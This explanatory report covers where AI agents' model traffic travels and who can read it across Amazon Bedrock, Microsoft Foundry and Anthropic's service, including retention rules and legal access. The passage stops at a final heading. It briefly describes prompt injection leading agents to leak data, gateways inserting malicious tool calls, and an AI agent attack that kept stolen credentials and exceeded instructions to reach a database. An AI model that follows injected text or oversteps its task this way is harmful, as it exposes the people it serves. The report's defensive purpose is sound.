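# Where an AI agent's language model runs, who can read its prompts, and what network isolation protects

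## What an agent sends to its model, and who could read it

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as repairing a fault in a company's software or sorting a mailbox. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and computing a reply from them takes specialised chips (accelerators) that few organisations own. So the agent program usually runs on a laptop or a company server, and the model runs elsewhere. The company that runs the model and answers requests is the inference host. It may be the company that trained the model (the model developer), as when Anthropic serves Claude, or a cloud company running a model that someone else trained.

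The agent sends nearly everything it works on to its model. Vendors assure customers that the model runs in a particular location, that nobody at the host can read the traffic, or that the software serving the model has no connection to the outside world. Each of these protects the data from some parties but not others. To judge an assurance, customers need to know fairly precisely what data is sent, what path it takes, and who handles it along the way.

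### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents work in much the same way. The agent program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a few facts about the machine and the user's request, then sends it to the inference host. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to run a tool, such as a shell command that prints a file. If the reply is a tool request, the agent program runs the command itself, appends the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. A single task can take hundreds of these rounds.

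The program resends everything because the model retains nothing between requests. OpenAI's interface has an option for the host to store the history and accept only the new part each time, but Codex does not use it. Bolin says this is mainly to keep every request self-contained and to support customers with zero data retention (ZDR), a promise that the host will not store prompts and responses once it has answered. Resending the history lets the host store less but means it receives the same text repeatedly.

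Some arithmetic makes the effect plain. Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose an agent's first request holds 5,000 tokens and each later request adds 3,000. The fortieth request then carries 122,000 tokens, and the forty together carry

40 × 5,000 + 3,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 39) = 2,540,000 tokens.

Suppose also that after request 5 the agent opens a configuration file containing a database password. Each of the next 35 requests includes the password, even if the task never needed it.

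Real sessions can send more text than that. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used Codex or Anthropic's equivalent, Claude Code. The sessions contained 357,161 calls to a model and 54.9 billion input tokens. The median call carried about 119,000 tokens of earlier conversation and 875 new ones. Conversations grew more slowly than in the example, by 1,700 to 1,800 tokens a step on average, but the average session had more than 80 calls, a figure raised by a few very long sessions. These developers were doing research work, so the figures may differ for an agent that handles invoices.

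A chat program also resends its conversation history, but a person types or pastes most of the text in it. An agent's tools add whole files, command output and web pages to the conversation, often without anyone checking them before the next request is sent. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) adds that agents hold working credentials for other services and accumulate sensitive material across sessions.

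When a conversation nears the model's length limit, the program replaces it with a summary, which may omit a password that appeared earlier. Zhu and colleagues saw this in 9.7 percent of sessions. By then the host has already received the password many times. With prompt caching, the host keeps the intermediate results of computation for text it has already processed and charges roughly a tenth of the normal price to reuse them. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) reports a case where Claude Code sent about 480,000 tokens per request, 99.3 percent of which came from the cache. Caching reduced the bill, but the program still sent the full conversation to the same host with every request.

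### The path of one request

The stages below are typical of a commercial service without special hardware protection. The text is encrypted as it travels between machines, normally with TLS, the protocol that also protects web pages.

| Stage | What happens there | State of the text | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent program | Assembles the conversation and runs tools | Unencrypted | The customer |
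| Gateway (optional) | Chooses a host, counts usage, forwards the request | Unencrypted | The gateway's operator |
| Host's entry point | Checks the account, turns text into tokens | Unencrypted | The inference host |
| Serving code | Schedules requests, loads the weights, manages the cache | Unencrypted, as tokens | The inference host |
| Accelerator | Does the arithmetic that produces the reply | Unencrypted, as numbers | The inference host, or a cloud company that rents it the machine |
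| Logs | Keep copies of some requests | Often encrypted on disk, readable with the key | Customer, gateway or host, depending on settings |

Anthropic's *Data usage* documentation states that Claude Code keeps session transcripts on the user's machine, in plain text, for 30 days by default. An intruder on that machine could read them without attacking a data centre.

A gateway, which customers tend to overlook, lets an agent reach many hosts through one address and one account. To do so, it ends the agent's encrypted connection and opens a second one to the host. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, point out that the gateway therefore holds prompts, tool results and credentials in readable form, and that its operator can alter replies as well as read them. An altered reply can contain a shell command that the agent program then runs. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party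 API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a measurement of 428 commodity gateways in which nine inserted malicious tool requests and 18 abused credentials that passed through them.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* names two servers that need the text unencrypted. One turns the prompt into tokens and handles most of the request's logic, and the other runs the model. Tokens are index numbers into the model's vocabulary, so anyone with the vocabulary can turn them back into words. Earlier attacks cited in *OpenPcc* (2026) also reconstructed users' prompts from the model's cached intermediate results.

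Ordinary encryption does not cover these stages because the host has to decrypt a prompt before the model can process it. Security engineers distinguish data in transit on a network, data at rest on a disk, and data in use inside a processor or its memory, as NVIDIA's *What Is Confidential Computing?* explains. Ordinary encryption protects the first two by scrambling the data. But a model multiplies numbers that stand for the words, and if those numbers are scrambled, the result is meaningless. A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise encryption "in transit and at rest" and still have every prompt in readable form on its servers. Defra's *Claude Code*, guidance from the UK's environment department, states that Anthropic encrypts data both in transit and at rest, and can still read prompts and responses in order to provide the service.

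### Hardware, operator, reader

Sales language often runs three questions together: on whose hardware the model runs, who operates it there, and who can read the traffic.

According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, customers can buy Claude on Google Cloud in a form that Anthropic manages or a form that Google manages. Whichever company manages it is the data processor, the company that handles the data on the customer's behalf. A customer who knows only that Claude runs in Google's cloud therefore doesn't know whose staff handle the data or whose retention rules apply.

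The company running the model may not be the only one that can read the text. If an inference host rents virtual machines, the cloud company underneath can inspect their memory unless special hardware prevents it, as *OpenPcc* explains, so there are two potential readers where the contract may name one. AWS's *Providing developers and data scientists with secure access to generative AI FMs* sensibly recommends a private network connection for reaching Amazon's model service without crossing the public internet, but the connection doesn't affect who can read the request once it arrives.

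### The parties to guard against

"Secure" means little until somebody says against whom. For an agent's traffic the list is roughly this:

- The host's staff can copy whatever their servers hold unencrypted, unless something stops them, and a gateway's staff are in the same position. For its consumer products, Anthropic says that employees have no access to conversations by default, with exceptions for users who consent and for reviews under its usage policy.
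- The model developer, where it is a separate company from the host, may receive everything or nothing, depending on the arrangement. It has reasons to want the text, among them training data and the policing of misuse.
- Other customers share the host's machines. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, cite attacks in which one customer infers another's prompts from the timing of a shared cache.
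- Outside intruders can break in at any stage of the path. Some need not break in, because the lengths of encrypted packets can give away part of a response to somebody watching the network.
- Courts and governments can order a host to hand over what it holds. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that private inference, which runs the model inside protected hardware, would put prompts beyond the reach of a subpoena. That depends on the hardware design holding up.
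- Malicious serving code receives the text in readable form as a matter of course. To steal it, the code needs some way to send it out, and network isolation (a configuration in which serving code can answer requests but cannot open connections to other machines) closes the most direct one.

The last danger can come through an ordinary software update. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used gateway program. These versions stole credentials from the machines that installed them (*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*).

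Prompt injection can let an attacker steal an agent's data without access to the path between the agent and its model. It is text in a document, web page or tool result that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. This is possible because the developer's instructions, the user's request and outside material all reach the model as tokens in a single sequence, with no enforced boundary between them. Protected hardware can keep the host's staff from reading the data, but Forough and colleagues stress that it does not stop an agent that follows injected text from giving the data away through its own tools.

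### What a customer can check

The most useful way to compare guarantees about who reads the traffic is by how much of each one a customer can verify. They appear below from least to most verifiable. This order doesn't reflect how many of the parties above each guarantee covers, and a less verifiable kind may well be the only one a customer can buy.

A contract ranks lowest because the customer can check its wording, and can sue, but cannot see the host's disks. Under zero data retention (ZDR), Anthropic promises not to store prompts and responses after returning the answer, but it may keep them where the law requires, and for up to two years if its safety systems flag a session. Its newest Fable and Mythos models require 30 days' retention and fall outside ZDR unless Anthropic expressly authorises it. According to Anthropic's *Zero data retention* page for Claude Code, ZDR does not cover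 a developer who signs in with a personal account. ZDR also restricts only storage, so the host still handles readable text while it computes.

Configuration is somewhat easier to check, since customers can inspect their own settings at any time. According to AWS, Amazon's model service does not log prompts by default, and if a customer turns logging on, it records full requests and responses under that customer's control. Customers still have to trust that the host's systems behave as the settings page describes.

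The next arrangement is zero operator access, in which the host builds its servers so that staff have no technical means of reading customer data on them. A single dishonest or careless employee can no longer break the host's promise not to read that data. The customer can read a description of the design and perhaps an auditor's report, but cannot confirm that the machine answering a given request matches either.

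Attestation addresses that gap. The hardware signs a statement identifying the code on the machine, and the client checks it before sending anything. The check establishes which code is running but, Xie and colleagues caution, not whether that code is harmless. Someone must have read the source code, and outsiders must be able to rebuild the same program from it. Without that, *OpenPcc* argues, encryption and deletion remain policy claims. Customers cannot add this protection by themselves. Zhou and colleagues evaluated 50 defences and found that every hardware or cryptographic protection against the provider needed the provider's cooperation. The largest hosts have been slow to offer it. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Amazon's service did not make attested inference available to its customers, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documented any. Anthropic has published a paper on the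 subject, but it is a research sketch.

Cryptography gives the strongest protection. Under fully homomorphic encryption, the host computes directly on encrypted text and returns an encrypted answer that only the customer can decrypt, so the prompt's secrecy depends on mathematics and the customer's own key. The method is slow. In *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026), processing an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens with Llama-3-8B, a small open model, took 94.5 seconds on one H100, a data-centre accelerator, and 25.3 seconds on eight. Those times don't include generating a reply. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) kept generation encrypted as well, using the much smaller GPT-2 small, and each generated token took 544 seconds. At that rate, a reply of 214 tokens, the median length in the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded,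 would take about 32 hours.

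## Amazon Bedrock: the cloud company runs other developers' models

Amazon Bedrock is a service from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, that sells access to models trained by Anthropic, OpenAI, NVIDIA and other companies. AWS is the inference host, while the model developer supplies a finished model and takes no part in serving it. This separation was much of the attraction for buyers in banking or medicine. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), Bedrock got through legal reviews and security questionnaires because of the assurance that developers never saw customers' data.

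### The model deployment account

An AWS account is a set of machines, storage and permissions that outsiders can enter only if its owner lets them. According to AWS's *Data protection*, each region (a group of data centres in one part of the world) has one model deployment account per model developer, and the Bedrock team owns and operates all of them. When a developer delivers a model, AWS makes a "deep copy" of the developer's inference and training software into the account and runs that copy. Developers have no access to these accounts, so AWS concludes that they cannot access Bedrock's logs or customers' prompts and completions.

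The conclusion holds for people, because Anthropic's engineers cannot log in to a machine in an account that is closed to them. But if serving code supplied by a developer could open an outside connection, it could send prompts to that developer without anyone logging in. AWS's 2024 documentation partly addressed this by describing "escrow" accounts that had no outbound permissions to Bedrock's accounts. This was narrower than network isolation, since it ruled out one destination and not the whole internet. The current text cites only the limits on account access. AWS may well block outbound connections anyway, as hosts do when they run a model they distrust in a network-isolated container, but *Data protection* contains no such promise.

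Customers also need to know whether they have bought Bedrock or Claude Platform on AWS, which uses the same logins and appears on the same invoice. Anthropic operates Claude Platform on AWS, and Digital Watch's *Anthropic launches Claude Platform on AWS with managed AI agent tools* explains that the data leaves AWS's boundary for processing. Bedrock's deployment accounts therefore do not protect that data.

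Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announced in December that customers could also have Claude on Bedrock inside their own data centres. The customer supplies the space and power, and AWS installs and runs the machines. Prompts stay in the customer's building, which may satisfy a law about where data must be kept, but AWS is still the inference host.

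### From a private network to the model

Suppose a bank runs a coding agent on a virtual machine with no route to the internet, in its private network at AWS. PrivateLink, AWS's system of private connections, gives Bedrock an address inside the bank's network. The agent program encrypts its request with TLS and sends it to that address. The request crosses Amazon's own network to a Bedrock endpoint (an entry point for applications' requests), then goes on to the serving code. The reply comes back the same way.

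PrivateLink at first supported only the bedrock-runtime endpoint. In February 2026, AWS extended it to a newer endpoint, bedrock-mantle (AWS, 2026). AWS also recommends that customers who keep records of their prompts use private connections to the storage and logging services that hold those records.

The private route keeps the bank's requests off the public internet, where an observer could try to learn something from the lengths of encrypted packets. The larger benefit is probably that the bank can disconnect the agent's machine from the internet and still use the model. An agent that has followed injected instructions then has fewer ways to send data out.

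But PrivateLink covers only the connection to the model. If the bank gives the agent a web-search tool or a mail account, data can leave through those. Even a private connection to Amazon's storage service can carry files to a stranger's bucket if the bank leaves the access rules open. Requests to the model also arrive in readable form on machines that AWS runs.

### Mantle and zero operator access

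In December 2025, AWS introduced Mantle, an inference engine for Bedrock that gives AWS staff no technical means of accessing customer data, according to AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*. Before Mantle, Bedrock followed AWS's general practice, under which staff could still access customer data if a task required it. They could enter only the systems they needed, and only while the task lasted, and AWS logged and audited any access to customer data.

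Engineers usually administer a remote computer by opening an interactive session through a program such as SSH or a serial console. AWS installs neither in Mantle, so its staff cannot log in to the machines this way. They manage them through automation and a set of programmed commands that AWS designed to protect customer data. New serving code must carry a valid signature to run. The machines that handle weights and prompts also have a NitroTPM, a component that computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the software the machine loads and signs it. The fingerprint changes if the software changes.

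Mantle runs on Nitro, the custom hardware and software that AWS uses to run its virtual machines. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) states that nobody can log in to a Nitro host or read the memory of the virtual machines on it. This keeps out the people who maintain the physical computers. Whoever sets up a virtual machine can normally log in to it, so Nitro alone does not keep out the Bedrock team, but Mantle blocks that login as well.

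Outsiders have some evidence to check. Wilson, an AWS vice president, lists a published description of Nitro's design, a 2023 review in which the security firm NCC Group affirmed AWS's claims about it, and service terms that make the limits on staff access legally binding. In 2026 AWS added the Nitro Isolation Engine, which comes with 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof that information cannot pass between virtual machines without authorisation. This is serious evidence, but nearly all of it concerns Nitro. NCC Group finished its review two years before Mantle existed, and the proof of isolation between customers' virtual machines doesn't cover what Mantle's serving code does with a prompt.

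Bedrock lacks attestation that customers can use. AWS lets customers verify the software on virtual machines that they rent and set up themselves, including machines with AI chips (AWS, 2025). Mantle uses the same capability internally, but AWS describes no way for a Bedrock customer to obtain Mantle's measurements or learn which code they correspond to. A customer who wants to check the machine before sending a prompt needs private inference on attested accelerators. In slides, Wilson calls claims without assurance "veneer security". Mantle provides more assurance than that, but most of it comes from AWS.

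The design also restricts only human access. Automated programs can store and examine prompts without any employee logging in, and AWS decides which programs to sign.

### What AWS keeps

Older statements that Bedrock stores nothing are out of date. As of 4 November 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that zero operator access applies to Bedrock "subject to" a list of exceptions, most of them for particular models.

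| Model or material | What AWS keeps | Who may examine it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 | All prompts and outputs, for up to 30 days | Automated systems, and AWS staff where a classifier has flagged the traffic |
| OpenAI's models, except four gpt-oss models | Flagged prompts and outputs, for up to 30 days | Automated systems |
| Images that appear to show child sexual abuse, with any model | Possibly the flagged image | AWS, which may report it to the authorities |

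A classifier here is a smaller automated system that marks requests as possible misuse. AWS does not share the retained text with model developers. Eligible customers can ask AWS for zero data retention on the OpenAI models. Retention has not changed for Claude models older than Fable 5. For example, no text is retained when a customer uses Claude Opus 4.8.

The list will soon be out of date. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), those models came out on 9 November, five days after the version of the list described here. Customers should check the current list before they send anything confidential to a newer model. They can also query the bedrock-mantle endpoint, which returns the retention modes that a given model accepts.

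AWS's *Data retention* arranges these modes on a scale from least to most permissive:

none < default < aws_review < provider_data_share

Under the "none" mode, AWS doesn't write prompts or outputs to durable storage. Under "default", the model's own policy applies. Under "aws_review", the customer also allows AWS staff to read the text. A fourth mode used to let AWS share text with the model developer, but AWS now calls it a legacy setting and shares nothing under it. Each model has a minimum mode, and Bedrock refuses requests from customers whose mode is lower. A project's setting overrides the account's, which overrides the model's default.

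If the bank sets its whole account to "none", its requests to Opus 4.8 succeed and AWS keeps nothing, but its requests to Fable 5.1 fail with an error. If the bank then creates a separate project with "aws_review" for one team, AWS keeps that team's Fable requests for up to 30 days. AWS still keeps none of the team's Opus 4.8 traffic from that project, because Opus permits "none" and a looser setting does not override it. This is a good control because when a model requires retention that the customer's setting forbids, the request fails and AWS keeps no data.

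The setting can still be misconfigured because it applies to one region at a time, and an unconfigured region falls back to each model's default. AWS publishes an organisation-wide policy that prevents employees from choosing any mode except "none", but the policy only blocks changes, so administrators must also set "none" in every region their agents use. Some developers will rely instead on "store=false", an option on individual requests, but certain models still keep the text for safety review, in a copy that the customer cannot retrieve.

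AWS's two documents also differ on how much its staff may read. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* mentions human review only for flagged traffic, whereas *Data retention* allows AWS to review any request to the Fable models. A cautious customer would assume that AWS may review any request to those models.

### Catching misuse in traffic that nobody may keep

When Fable 5 first reached Bedrock on 9 June 2026, customers could use it only if they let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which required 30 days' retention and human review. AWS warned in its launch post that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary". Three days later, AWS withdrew the model at the request of Anthropic, which cited a US export-control directive. Fable 5 later returned with what AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* calls stronger guardrails against misuse. By September, when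 Fable 5.1 came out, AWS was holding and reviewing prompts and outputs itself and did not require customers to share them with Anthropic.

Anthropic wants the text kept because serious misuse can be invisible in any single request. For example, one request might ask for a script to list the machines on a network. Another, from a different account, might ask for help with a login error, and a third might ask how to compress a large folder. A system that checks each request and then deletes it would pass all three. Only a system that can compare them has a chance of recognising a break-in. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that some attackers use credentials stolen from legitimate businesses. Their requests appear to come from a trusted customer, so the abuse is hard to detect without comparing it with that customer's normal behaviour.

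*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one such attack, from Anthropic's September threat report, that targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent handed parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. The same monitoring could reveal a customer's own agent exceeding its instructions, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into a database. So the argument for retention is plausible, though Anthropic's announcement gives no figures for how many attacks it caught only because it had kept the text.

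Customers objected strongly in June, and InfoQ collected their reasons. The cloud security researcher Chris Farris argued that Bedrock's whole value had been its neutral position between companies and model developers. Once Anthropic received the data, customers had to amend contracts, add Anthropic to their lists of data processors and reconsider the legal basis for each use. Hospitals and others with health data had the required privacy agreement with AWS but perhaps not with Anthropic. Farris also pointed out that US authorities could demand data from Anthropic, an American company. A German practitioner called the change a "deal breaker". Others were angry that the data-sharing setting went live at the same time as the model, without notice to security teams, and that changes to it appeared in AWS's audit log under a source name that existing alarms might not cover.

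Keeping the text at AWS addresses several of these complaints, because Anthropic no longer receives anything and the agreement with AWS covers the whole arrangement again. It does not address the complaint about American authorities, because AWS is also an American company. For customers with that concern, AWS has a separate European Sovereign Cloud, with EU-based staff and its own corporate structure under German law. Fröhlich and Söldner report in *AWS Sovereign Cloud* that AWS announced Mantle for it in May 2026, along with Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and open-weight models from Mistral and OpenAI.

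It also doesn't remove the objection to keeping the text at all. Thirty days of an agent's traffic, including all the files and passwords in it, would be valuable to a thief. Some customers must also follow rules about who may see certain material, such as privileged legal papers or drug-safety reports. Under those rules, an AWS reviewer is an outsider just as an Anthropic reviewer is.

Anthropic developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) with AWS, Google, Microsoft and more than 100 customers as an attempt at a compromise. The customer stores the prompts and outputs in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of attacks, weapons development or stolen credentials. When they find something, they create a report called a Safety Case, which goes to the customer's security team and contains no prompts or responses.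 No employee of Anthropic or the cloud company reads the conversations. Pogorelec adds that on Bedrock, AWS operates the monitoring and the data stays within AWS's environment.

Until 31 December 2026, eligible customers may use Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock with zero data retention. AWS limits this to internal use, so a software company that wants to build Fable into a product for its own clients may not qualify. After that date AWS will keep all Fable traffic for up to 30 days, and the customer-held storage is supposed to take over for those who want it. AWS's documentation still described that storage as planned in early November, but by 25 November EFS was in public beta and supported Bedrock, among other services.

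*Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) objected before the launch that keeping a compulsory copy yourself is not the same as having no copy. That is right, and it matters for security because an intruder who has taken over the bank's cloud account may be able to read the stored conversations, and perhaps the Safety Cases that were meant to expose the intrusion. EFS also sends its warnings to the customer, which is of little use if the customer is misusing the model, though restricting the programme to eligible organisations presumably reduces that risk. Still, for a bank mainly concerned about outsiders reading its files, EFS is clearly better than 30 days of storage at AWS with possible review by AWS staff. OpenAI adopted a similar policy in August 2026, according to The Stack, so customers will probably find similar arrangements wherever they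 buy the most capable models.

### Two settings that move or copy the text

Cross-region inference lets Bedrock send a request to another region for processing, usually because that region has spare capacity. A geographic profile limits the possible destinations. AWS's *Introducing India cross-Region inference for OpenAI GPT-5.6 models on Amazon Bedrock* describes one that uses only two regions, both in India. A global profile has no such limit. At its launch, Fable 5.1 was available on Bedrock through a US profile and a global one, so a company outside the United States that wanted the model had to accept that its prompts might be processed abroad.

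AWS keeps any text it retains in the region that processed the request, but log entries appear only in the region where the request began. A company in Frankfurt that used the global profile could see only Frankfurt in its monitoring while 30 days of its prompts were stored on another continent. Customers who must keep data in one country need to restrict the profiles their agents can use, because PrivateLink controls how a request reaches Bedrock but not where Bedrock sends it afterwards.

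The other setting is invocation logging, an optional record of full prompts and outputs that the customer keeps. It is separate from AWS's abuse detection, so a customer with retention set to "none" can still keep a complete archive. Teams have good reason to do so, because the log may be the only way to find out why an agent deleted the wrong file.

But zero operator access doesn't extend to these logs, and anyone with permission to read the storage can read the prompts. Trend Micro's *Enable Encryption for Model Invocation Log S3 Destination* rates it a high risk not to encrypt the logs with a key that the customer manages. Encryption helps only if few people and programs can use the key. Because an agent resends its conversation at every step, the log would hold the database password from the earlier example at least 35 times.

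## Claude in Microsoft Foundry: the model developer operates on another company's hardware

On Bedrock, AWS owns the machines and runs the model. Microsoft Foundry, the part of Microsoft's Azure cloud that sells access to AI models, works differently for Claude. Microsoft handles the login and billing, but Anthropic runs the model and processes the prompts, even in the configuration where Microsoft supplies the machines and the data is in Azure.

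The arrangement grew out of a partnership that Microsoft, NVIDIA and Anthropic announced in November 2025. During a preview, Foundry sent every Claude request to Anthropic's infrastructure. In June 2026 Microsoft made Claude generally available and added a configuration that runs it on NVIDIA machines inside Azure.

### Two hosting options, one operator

Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* lists two hosting options, "Hosted on Azure" and "Hosted on Anthropic". Anthropic operates the inference service for both, using Azure's infrastructure for the first and its own for the second. It is also the data processor for both, so its retention rules apply either way.

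The Hosted on Azure option has fewer models. After the release of Fable 5.2 in November 2026, Foundry offered 18 Claude models, seven of which could run on Azure, including Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The Fable and Mythos models run only on Anthropic's infrastructure, as do some features that agents use, such as running code and storing uploaded files on the host's side. On Azure, a request for one of these features fails with an error. At launch, Anthropic said in *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* that it aimed to bring the two options to parity over time.

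Under either option, the agent program sends its request to an Azure address. The response carries two tracking numbers, one from Anthropic and one from Azure's API management gateway. The gateway presumably handles the text in readable form, as other gateways do. With Hosted on Azure, Anthropic stays in the path, and Microsoft also owns the computers whose memory holds the prompt.

Under that option, Anthropic stores retained prompts and responses on Azure, including any that its safety systems flag. Operational data that contains no prompts, such as classifier scores and billing records, goes to Anthropic's systems elsewhere. The people who review flagged text work for Anthropic, even though the text is stored on Azure. For the Fable and Mythos models, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that none of its staff can read retained conversations by default. A small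 group of approved reviewers can read them in cases such as a safety flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

Which company reads a customer's prompts in Foundry can depend on the model, even when the models are on the same Azure bill. Anthropic processes prompts sent to Claude, so a US hospital that sends Claude patient records through Foundry needs a health-privacy agreement with Anthropic under either hosting option, although it buys the service from Microsoft. Microsoft itself operates the OpenAI models in the Foundry catalogue, and it states that prompts sent to them are not available to OpenAI.

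### Four routes to Claude

The table compares the routes as of early December 2026. AWS's *Regional availability by models* lists a single-region option for Bedrock in addition to the geographic and global profiles, though not every model supports all three.

| Route | Hardware owner | Operator | Who may retain prompts | Where the customer can confine processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS | One region or one geography, Europe included; otherwise global |
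| Foundry, Hosted on Azure | Microsoft | Anthropic | Anthropic, in Azure storage | The United States; otherwise global |
| Foundry, Hosted on Anthropic | Anthropic or its suppliers | Anthropic | Anthropic | No choice: global only |
| Anthropic's own service | Anthropic or its suppliers | Anthropic | Anthropic | The United States; otherwise global |

The hardware cells for Anthropic are vague because its documentation refers only to "Anthropic infrastructure". Anthropic rents much of its computing capacity from cloud companies, so one of them may well own some of that infrastructure.

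AWS holds the required 30-day copy of Fable 5.2's prompts on Bedrock, while Anthropic holds it on Foundry. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, ZDR is unavailable in any Azure subscription (the unit to which Microsoft bills usage) that can access a model with this retention requirement. A company with ZDR therefore has to open a second subscription for Fable, unless it qualifies for the same temporary exception as on Bedrock. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that the original rule led Microsoft, which sells these models, to restrict its own staff's use of them.

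### Global processing and the missing European zone

Under Foundry's "Global Standard" deployment, inference may run in any available part of the world. "US Data Zone Standard" keeps it in the United States. The US zone is available only with "Hosted on Azure" and costs 1.1 times the standard rate for every token.

Anthropic's *Data residency* describes a similar choice for Anthropic's own service, but with separate settings for processing and storage. A customer can have inference run in the United States or globally, but data can be stored only in the United States. If a French company leaves inference on "global", a prompt might be processed in Europe, while anything Anthropic retains would be stored in the United States.

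Claude in Foundry had no European zone at the June launch, and customers complained immediately. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* reported that the most popular comment on LinkedIn was a question about whether all processing could stay in the EU. One practitioner said that a large Dutch bank forbids using Anthropic's models through Foundry because it can't. An IT architect in cancer care said their organisation used OpenAI's models on Azure because it needed guaranteed European inference, which Azure offers for those models.

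The way Foundry presents regions causes some of the confusion. A customer can create a Claude deployment in Sweden and receive a European address, but with Global Standard the computation may happen in the United States. During the preview, Sondre (2026) asked on Microsoft's support forum, in *Timeline for Claude in Microsoft Foundry to run on Azure EU infrastructure*, when inference would run in Europe. A Microsoft moderator confirmed that selecting Sweden Central or Germany West Central did not keep inference there.

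The gap was still open at the end of November. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* marks Foundry in Europe as "Coming soon", but the same page says European customers can select country-specific deployments through Foundry. The technical documentation, which is the better guide for customers, lists only the global and US options.

Microsoft has moved faster with Copilot, its assistant for Word, Outlook and other office programs. Lamanna (2026) writes in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* that Claude in Copilot will process European customers' data inside the EU Data Boundary by the end of 2026. The boundary is Microsoft's commitment to store and process data within the EU and four neighbouring countries. Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) adds that Microsoft will switch the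 models on by default on 9 December unless an administrator has disabled them. None of this applies to Foundry, so an office worker's Claude requests through Copilot could soon stay in Europe while a coding agent's requests through Foundry do not.

### Rules that follow the servers and rules that follow the company

Some laws do depend on where data is. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU-Region für Claude*, argues that German firms usually ask for a European region because of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, but that the German tax code is a stronger reason. The tax code restricts where a business may keep its accounting records, while the GDPR allows personal data to leave the EU under certain safeguards. A European region makes GDPR compliance simpler, but if an American company's staff can open the data from the United States, that access can itself count as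 a transfer out of the EU.

A government's power to demand data depends more on which company controls the data than on where it is stored. In 2013, US prosecutors served Microsoft with a warrant for emails stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed that the warrant did not reach data held abroad. In 2018, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires communications and cloud providers subject to US jurisdiction to preserve or disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States.

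Under the act, prosecutors still need a warrant or another valid legal order, which the provider can contest. European law generally doesn't accept a foreign court's order as sufficient grounds for handing over personal data unless an international agreement supports it, so a provider may face conflicting duties. The act doesn't require a provider to produce text it never kept or to be able to decrypt what it holds.

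InfoQ points out that the CLOUD Act applies to Anthropic as an American company. It also applies to Microsoft and AWS. A European zone on Foundry would therefore help the Dutch bank meet rules about where processing happens, but a US warrant could still reach whatever Anthropic or Microsoft retained. For a customer worried about American courts, the amount of text the host keeps matters more than the servers' country.

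US jurisdiction can also affect whether the model is available at all. In June, a US export-control directive led AWS to withdraw Fable 5, and running the model in a European data centre would not have prevented this. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* that later that month Austria urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic itself inside the bloc, not just the servers that run its models.

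### The order to preserve OpenAI's logs

A civil lawsuit can also change what a host keeps. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they argued that conversations deleted by ChatGPT users might contain evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and API traffic without ZDR. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats and API logs within 30 days. The order required it to keep them indefinitely, including data from customers unconnected to the dispute. If an agent had read a company's contracts through the API without ZDR in June 2025, OpenAI would have had to keep copies of them.

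ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and API traffic under ZDR were exempt. With ZDR, OpenAI had no stored text to preserve, which is good evidence that ZDR is valuable if the host keeps its promise. But ZDR terms such as Anthropic's make an exception for legal requirements, so a court could in principle order a host to start storing text.

OpenAI's general duty to save new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside and continue saving logs from accounts that the publishers identified. In a separate evidence dispute, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

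The preservation order bound OpenAI and concerned the logs it held. Customers who used OpenAI's models through Azure had much the same models as OpenAI's direct customers, but they sent their prompts to Microsoft, which doesn't make them available to OpenAI.

### One setting, a different recipient

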